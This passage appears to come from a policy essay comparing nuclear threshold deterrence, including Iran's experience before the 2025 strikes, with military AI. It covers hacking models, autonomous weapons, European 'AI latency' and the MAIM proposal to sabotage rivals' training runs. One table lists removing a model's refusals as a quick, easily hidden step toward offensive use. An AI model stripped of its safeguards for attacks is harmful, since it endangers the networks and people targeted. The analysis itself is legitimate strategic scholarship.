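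Standards are less effective against secret military use. Airlines follow international aviation rules partly because they want to land in other countries. An intelligence service that runs a hacking model on its own computers has no similar incentive to follow a standard, and other governments could not easily tell if it broke one. Horowitz and Kahn name autonomous systems, intelligence, maintenance and logistics as core military functions, but not hacking, where a general-purpose model is closest to being a weapon. Their approach works better where an army has its own reasons to comply. A commander doesn't want a targeting system that mistakes a school for a barracks, so may accept testing rules that also reassure allies.

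## Can a state stay at the threshold if there is no weaponization step?

Export limits and inspections are meant to stop a state that wants a capability, but some states also stop by choice. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 states that have ever been able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Only ten of them built nuclear weapons, although 17 of the other 22 had run a weapons programme at some point. Japan has had the technology and material for a bomb for decades without building one.

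Threshold status like Japan's can last if other governments know roughly where the line is and believe that the state might cross it if attacked but won't otherwise. They also need time to react if it does cross, because a rival that expects no warning has a reason to act early. A weaponization step helps with most of this because it gives the state something specific to refrain from and usually gives rivals some months to respond. If a frontier model can go into military use with almost no further work, it is unclear what an AI threshold state would be refraining from.

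### Deterrence without a bomb

In March 1977 the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He said that whether this happened depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann uses the episode in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) to introduce a theory of how states without a bomb can deter others. The theory covers three kinds of threat.

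| Deterrence by | What the state threatens | When the punishment would come | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | To build nuclear weapons | Months or years later | Egypt in 1961, if Israel built them |
| Delayed attack | To build a weapon and then use it | Later in the war | Japan, implicitly, towards China and North Korea |
| Doubt | To use a weapon it might already have | Possibly at once | Iraq in 1990–91 |

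A threat to build a bomb is fairly easy to believe, but it frightens a rival less than a threat to use one. Doubt about whether a state already has a bomb can frighten a rival without deterring an attack. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the 1991 Gulf War, feared that Iraq might already have a nuclear device, but the coalition attacked anyway.

Every deterrent threat includes a promise not to punish a rival that holds back. The state must make the rival believe this promise, because a rival that expects the same punishment either way has no reason to hold back.

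Threshold states face problems with deterrence that nuclear powers don't. An attacker may destroy the nuclear plants or win the war before the bomb is ready. In 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in little more than a month. The attacker's leaders may also care little about consequences that arrive years later, perhaps under a successor. Building a bomb would be expensive and would probably bring sanctions, so rivals may doubt that the threshold state would carry out its threat. The attempt to deter can also provoke an attack. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases from 1942 to 2000 in which governments seriously considered bombing a rival's nuclear plants.

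Fuhrmann thinks latent deterrence can still work under certain conditions. Rivals must know that the state can make fissile material, because this ability shortens the time it needs to build a bomb and shows that it is serious. The stakes must also be high enough to justify a bomb. Nobody expected Japan to build one when Russian aircraft briefly entered its airspace in 2006, for example. If the state is threatening only to build a bomb, it must also show restraint by complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and by avoiding explosives work that has no civilian use. Avoiding a type of work shows little if nobody needs to do it to get a weapon, so this kind of restraint depends on there being a weaponization step.

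### Threats become easier to believe, and promises harder

Tristan Volpe's *Atomic Leverage* (2017) studies states that used the prospect of a bomb to win concessions from the United States. Japan bargained for the return of Okinawa, South Korea sought plutonium technology in the early 1970s to keep American troops from leaving, and North Korea demanded energy aid two decades later.

As a state gets closer to a bomb, its threat to build one becomes more believable, but so does the worry that it won't keep a promise to stop. Volpe (2018) concludes in *Threatening Proliferation* that a state has the most bargaining power when it first becomes able to make fissile material. Volpe's summary for the NPS Foundation describes bargaining power as an upside-down U, low for states with very little nuclear capability and for those with a great deal.

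A simple calculation shows where this curve comes from. Let a be the chance that the state builds a bomb if its rival leaves it alone, b the chance that it builds one if the rival attacks, and L the harm to the rival from facing a nuclear-armed state. By holding back, the rival avoids an expected harm of:

(b − a) × L

The percentages below are invented to show the pattern.

| Position of the state | Arms if left alone (a) | Arms if attacked (b) | Difference |
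|---|---|---|---|
| Has only a research reactor | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| Can make fissile material | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| Is close to a finished weapon | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Has already decided, its rivals think | 95% | 95% | None |

Volpe and Fuhrmann disagree about how quickly a has to rise. Volpe argues that once a state can both produce and weaponize fissile material, others come to see a bomb as inevitable. Fuhrmann thinks a restrained state can keep a low even with an advanced programme. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), written after the strikes on Iran, he still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan well placed, because all three can make fissile material and few foreigners think they are working on a bomb.

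### Can latency replace an arsenal?

An older debate concerns whether nuclear powers could give up their warheads and rely on latency. Michael Mazarr argued in the 1990s for "virtual nuclear arsenals", in which governments would dismantle their weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them. The threat of rebuilding would deter attack, and the risk of accidental nuclear war would fall. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz called such arsenals "at best a shaky deterrent". He expected every state to hurry to rearm in a crisis, for fear that a rival would do so first.

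Statistical studies disagree on whether latency helps the states that have it. Mehta and Whitlark compared states' enrichment and reprocessing abilities with how they fared in military and bargaining disputes, and found that latency made coercion more likely and provided no deterrence. An earlier study by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that latent states were less likely to be targeted in a dispute. The effect of latency is hard to isolate. Whitlark and Mehta find that states seek it largely for security reasons, including long rivalries, and a state with a dangerous rival would probably face more coercion whether or not it could enrich uranium.

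### How Iran used its threshold

In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Eric Brewer, a former counterproliferation director at the US National Security Council, examines the mechanism through Iran's recent experience. Iran had long relied on three deterrents: allied armed groups such as Hezbollah, a large missile force and the ability to build a bomb. It had rarely threatened openly to build one before the regional war that began with Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023.

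For about six months Iran's strategy seemed to work. By early February 2024, groups allied with Iran had attacked American forces more than 170 times. Washington at first responded with limited strikes, mostly on minor targets. It also persuaded European governments not to censure Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because it feared that Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme. Iran sped up its production of 60 percent enriched uranium straight after the November meeting. In January 2024 the head of its atomic energy organisation said on television that Iran had already achieved deterrence.

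The threats became explicit in April. Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria on 1 April, and Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel on 13 April. While Tehran waited for Israel's response, the officer in charge of defending its nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Israel then destroyed air-defence equipment near one nuclear site and went no further. Iranian officials may have concluded that the warning had worked.

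### How the threshold became a liability

Iran's other two deterrents weakened badly over the next six months. In September Israel killed Hezbollah's leaders and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. In October it struck Iran, destroying the country's best air defences and twelve of the machines that mixed its missile fuel. Iran now depended more on the option of building a bomb but was less able to protect it.

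Iranian leaders seem to have understood the danger. Brewer points out that their public threats became rarer in October, when an Israeli attack on the nuclear sites seemed most likely. The head of the nuclear programme instead stressed how many steps Iran would have to take to leave the NPT. Iran also supported talks on a ceasefire in Gaza and sought a new nuclear agreement.

Iran's secret work went in the other direction. American and Israeli intelligence had been detecting research useful for a weapon since about March 2024. By July, US agencies had dropped their statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Around the end of the year, Iran reportedly began looking for a quicker route to a crude one. Its diplomats were trying to reassure foreign governments that already knew about this research.

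### Why Israel attacked

A rival that is considering a first strike has to compare the cost with the likely benefit. Suppose a strike would lower the chance that the state builds a bomb from a to s, and that K is the cost to the attacker, including any retaliation. Attacking pays if:

(a − s) × L > K

If L is 100 and a strike would cut the chance of a bomb from 60 percent to 20 percent, the attacker would accept losses of up to 40 from striking. If the strike cut the chance only from 10 percent to 5 percent, the attacker would accept losses of up to 5. By June 2025, Iran's secret research had raised a, its weak air defences had lowered s, and the damage to Hezbollah and the missile force had lowered K. Brewer similarly attributes the attack to Iran's conventional weakness and a nuclear programme that was advanced enough to alarm its enemies and vulnerable enough to tempt them to strike.

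Brewer concludes that Iran's growing nuclear capability made the country less secure and helped cause the attack. There is good evidence that it affected the timing, because Israel treated Iran's expanded weapons research as a key reason to act. But Israel also feared that Iran was about to mass-produce ballistic missiles, and the Trump administration approved a kind of attack that the Biden administration had opposed. American pressure probably explains why Israel spared the enrichment plants in October 2024, when Iran could already have made material for a bomb quickly.

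Iran's failure is hard to explain with Fuhrmann's theory. Iran could make fissile material, faced very high stakes and hadn't ordered a bomb, so it arguably met every condition for success. Fuhrmann also expected enrichment plants to make an attack less attractive, because a state can scatter or bury them. Iran had done both, and Israel and the United States bombed the plants anyway, although the bombs couldn't reach uranium stored in deep tunnels. Volpe's account fits better, since Iran could threaten easily but struggled to reassure. Still, Iran is only one country, with unusually hostile rivals and a history of concealment, so its failure is weaker evidence about Japan or the Netherlands.

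For about 20 years, the weaponization step gave Iran a recognisable place to stop, and US intelligence could keep reporting that Iran had not resumed weaponization work. Signs that this work was under way then gave Israel a reason to attack before it was finished.

### Removing the weaponization step

The closest AI counterpart to Iran in 2023 would be a state that has a capable model, enough computers to run it and an established cyber force, but has decided not to use the model for attacks. Other governments would have trouble finding a point where that state had stopped.

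| Possible line | Why it is weak for hacking |
|---|---|
| Having a capable model | Anyone may download one |
| Removing the model's refusals | Quick and easy to hide, and some models hardly refuse |
| Building a cyber force | The major powers did this before models could hack |
| Entering a rival's network | Intelligence services already do it to spy |
| Damaging the network | Visible, but only after the attack |

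The state would also have little reason to stop at the threshold. A government that builds a nuclear bomb risks sanctions and violates the NPT if it is a party. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. A government that gives its hackers a better model breaks no comparable treaty, spends little and can reverse the decision the next day. Because it risks so little by taking this step, it earns little credit for holding back.

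A state's promise to stop at the threshold would be hard to verify. The NSA reportedly used Claude Mythos for defence before it began exploring offensive uses, and both draw on the same skills. An inspector would have to read the agency's requests to the model to distinguish the two, and no intelligence service is likely to allow that. Whitlark and Mehta observe that in tense regions, even states with purely civilian nuclear programmes may struggle to prove that they are civilian. A state with a hacking model would find this even harder, because it would have no unfinished weaponization step to show inspectors as evidence.

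Rivals would also have little time to react. A state that already uses an older model in its operations might have a downloaded replacement ready in about two weeks, and outsiders might not notice. In the first formula, rivals would have to assume that a is already close to b for any major cyber power, so that power's offer to hold back would be worth almost nothing to them.

Autonomous weapons raise the same problem in a different form. A military whose drones could attack on their own, but still need an operator's approval, is at a threshold most people would recognise, but it could cross it unseen by dropping the approval requirement. In a crisis, two opposing armies could each suspect the other of having already done so, and an army that kept its operators in control might fear losing the first battle because of it.

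Waltz's fear about virtual nuclear arsenals applies well here. A government that can't tell whether a rival is holding back has reason to assume the rival isn't and to field its own systems quickly. Pete Hegseth's order to deploy new models within 30 days is consistent with this, although it might equally reflect impatience with slow purchasing.

An AI threshold also wouldn't give a state much of a deterrent. A state can frighten rivals with a nuclear test and still use the weapon's design afterward, but demonstrating a software exploit shows defenders what to repair. A government could instead publish its model's results on a test network, which would prove general skill but not that the model can get into a particular power grid. Threatening to adopt military AI would do little to deter rivals who assume that everyone is adopting it.

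### Why this might not lead to war

If rivals can't see a state cross the threshold, they also can't tell when to attack. Israel bombed Iran when Iran's weapons research seemed to be advancing and its defences were weak. A state that puts a new model into an existing cyber force gives its rivals no such signal and few useful targets. Copies of an open-weight model like Kimi K3 are on computers around the world, so bombing a data centre would hardly lower the chance that the state has the capability. In the second formula, s would be almost as high as a, so the attacker would take on all the losses and risks of a strike for almost no benefit.

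Civilian use also makes a state's AI capability unlikely to provoke other governments. Fuhrmann compares Argentina and Belgium, which in the early 1980s would have needed about the same time to build a bomb. Only Argentina worried other governments, because only Argentina had an active programme to make fissile material. Such programmes attract attention partly because they are difficult and expensive. Of the 18 countries that tried to develop centrifuge enrichment, seven succeeded. Buying AI chips or subscribing to a frontier model isn't evidence of military intent, since hospitals and banks do the same. A state that saw every large AI customer as dangerous would have to threaten most of the world, including its own allies.

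A better model usually brings a much smaller advantage than a first nuclear weapon does. The major powers have also tolerated one another's hacking for decades without bombing the hackers' offices.

Despite these arguments, a state with a cyber force and a capable model can't stay just short of a military hacking capability in any way that its rivals could recognise. But the arguments do weaken the claim that this leads to war, because the lack of a visible step makes a preventive strike pointless as well as making promises worthless. The more likely result is a continuous race to adopt new models, with every government assuming the worst about the others. This race would be dangerous mainly in a crisis, when a power failure or a lost satellite link might look like the start of an attack.

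The reassurance fails if a government believes that a rival's next model will give the rival permanent superiority. L would then be enormous, and even a small chance of delaying the model might seem to justify an attack. The target would probably be the large, visible data centre training that model.

A state can still stop short of some military uses. Autonomous weapons require airframes and munitions, and a large air campaign requires the kind of targeting platform that took the Pentagon years to build. A government can refrain from buying these, and others can partly check that it has refrained. But it mostly gives up hardware, data systems and trained staff, which have little to do with whether it has a frontier model.

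### AI latency as insurance

One response is to put the threshold at a different point. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposes that European countries aim for "AI latency", the ability to produce a good-enough model quickly if a crisis cuts Europe off from the best ones. A country with AI latency uses foreign frontier models in normal times but keeps the people, data and computers it would need to build a replacement.

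Ward-Jackson and McBride base the idea on Japan's nuclear position and present it as a compromise between building a complete European digital industry and relying entirely on American suppliers. The first would cost an estimated $300 billion and take a decade, while the second would be cheap but leave Europe with no fallback. They would start with a group of willing countries, each with a national centre for open-source AI. France might use the company Mistral for this, and Britain might expand its AI Security Institute.

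These centres would regularly adapt leading open-weight models, as Singapore already does in its SEA-LION programme. The group would share computing power and datasets, train engineers in every stage of building a model, and have government departments practise switching suppliers. It would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions or the loss of access to models in critical sectors. Ward-Jackson and McBride compare this trigger to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which commits members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

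A month after the article appeared, an order from Washington to Anthropic cut foreign users off from the company's newest models for up to 18 days. A European ministry with a tested open-weight replacement could have carried on with most office work during that time. A European security agency looking for flaws in its own networks would have been worse off, because the best open-weight models were still months behind at hacking.

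AI latency is only loosely comparable to nuclear latency. Japan's plutonium gives its neighbours a reason for caution because Japan might use it to build nuclear weapons, which it has never had. Europe's reserve would only restore a weaker version of the AI it had been using before a supplier cut it off. AI latency therefore works mainly as insurance. It could deter a supplier from threatening to withdraw access, since cutting Europe off would achieve less, but it wouldn't deter a military attack. Europe also avoids Volpe's dilemma, because no rival is likely to attack Germany for being able to adapt an open-weight model, so Germany doesn't have to promise never to do it.

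One practical objection is that the best open-weight models are Chinese, and European governments may not want to depend on them in a crisis with China. They could keep copies of older models, which nobody can withdraw, but these would fall behind. The crisis might also interrupt deliveries of American chips. Adapting a downloaded model might take days or weeks, whereas training a large one from scratch could take many months even on thousands of advanced chips. So a reserve of skilled engineers would be useful quickly only if somebody else had recently published a good model. Agreeing on the trigger could also be hard, because a cut-off might hurt one member badly and leave another untouched.

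The idea best suits rich countries with good engineers and some computing power but no leading frontier developer, such as Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States and China already have leading developers, so they don't need a substitute. Poorer countries could download the same models, but many would lack the chips to run them for a whole government.

Calling the policy "latency" also overstates its military restraint. If a state has a cyber force and has adapted a capable model, stored it on its own computers and practised using it, it could use the model for attacks without any of the crisis measures that Ward-Jackson and McBride describe.

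### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) puts the line much higher. It describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it and secretly spoiling a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Each state would know this and so would not make the attempt.

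The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. But nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened, while sabotage is meant to keep the project from succeeding, which Fuhrmann and other scholars call deterrence by denial. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that something like this already exists between the leading AI powers, because data centres are large and vulnerable. They want governments to make this standoff safer, for instance by stating clearly how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

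The proposal has an advantage over a line drawn at military use. A training run that might give a state decisive superiority would probably be very large, so rivals would be more likely to find it than to notice a new model in a cyber unit. The proposal also addresses the one case in which a preventive attack might seem worthwhile, and tries to make the threat of attack clear enough that nobody has to carry it out.

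Its main weakness is that the line is vague. The training runs that produce the best hacking models also produce the best commercial programming assistants, and no test distinguishes building an ordinary product from bidding for dominance. A limit on computing power would be clearer, but better algorithms would let developers get around it.

Sabotage also has to happen before the developer has trained the model and copied the weights. After that, destroying the data centre limits how many copies the developer can run but doesn't remove the capability. A rival that fears being late therefore has a reason to strike early, on poor evidence. The threat of a limited cyberattack might be believable, but the developer could easily recover from the attack. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be much more serious, but the threat would be harder to believe because either country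 could respond with nuclear weapons.

MAIM, like latent deterrence, needs a credible promise as well as a threat. A state that stays below the line must trust its rivals not to sabotage it. But rivals would benefit from secretly slowing its ordinary training runs even if it wasn't seeking dominance, and the sabotage can look like a technical fault. A government that expects sabotage whether or not it stays below the line has less reason to hold back.

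Iran offers a partial comparison. Its enemies threatened its nuclear programme for years, and it put an enrichment plant under a mountain and later did weapons research in secret. But it also held back from building a bomb for two decades, partly because it feared attack. An AI power under a similar threat might scatter its training across hidden sites, which would slow the work but also make the project harder for rivals to monitor.

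MAIM clearly applies in full only to the United States and China, which both have leading developers and the means to attack each other's. Russia could probably sabotage other states' projects without having much of its own for them to sabotage. Smaller states lack both leading developers and the means to attack those of other states. A government that runs a downloaded model on a few hundred chips to attack its neighbours' networks isn't seeking world dominance, so nobody would invoke MAIM against it. Its neighbours could bomb the building that houses the chips, but the government could download the model again the next day and rent chips elsewhere.
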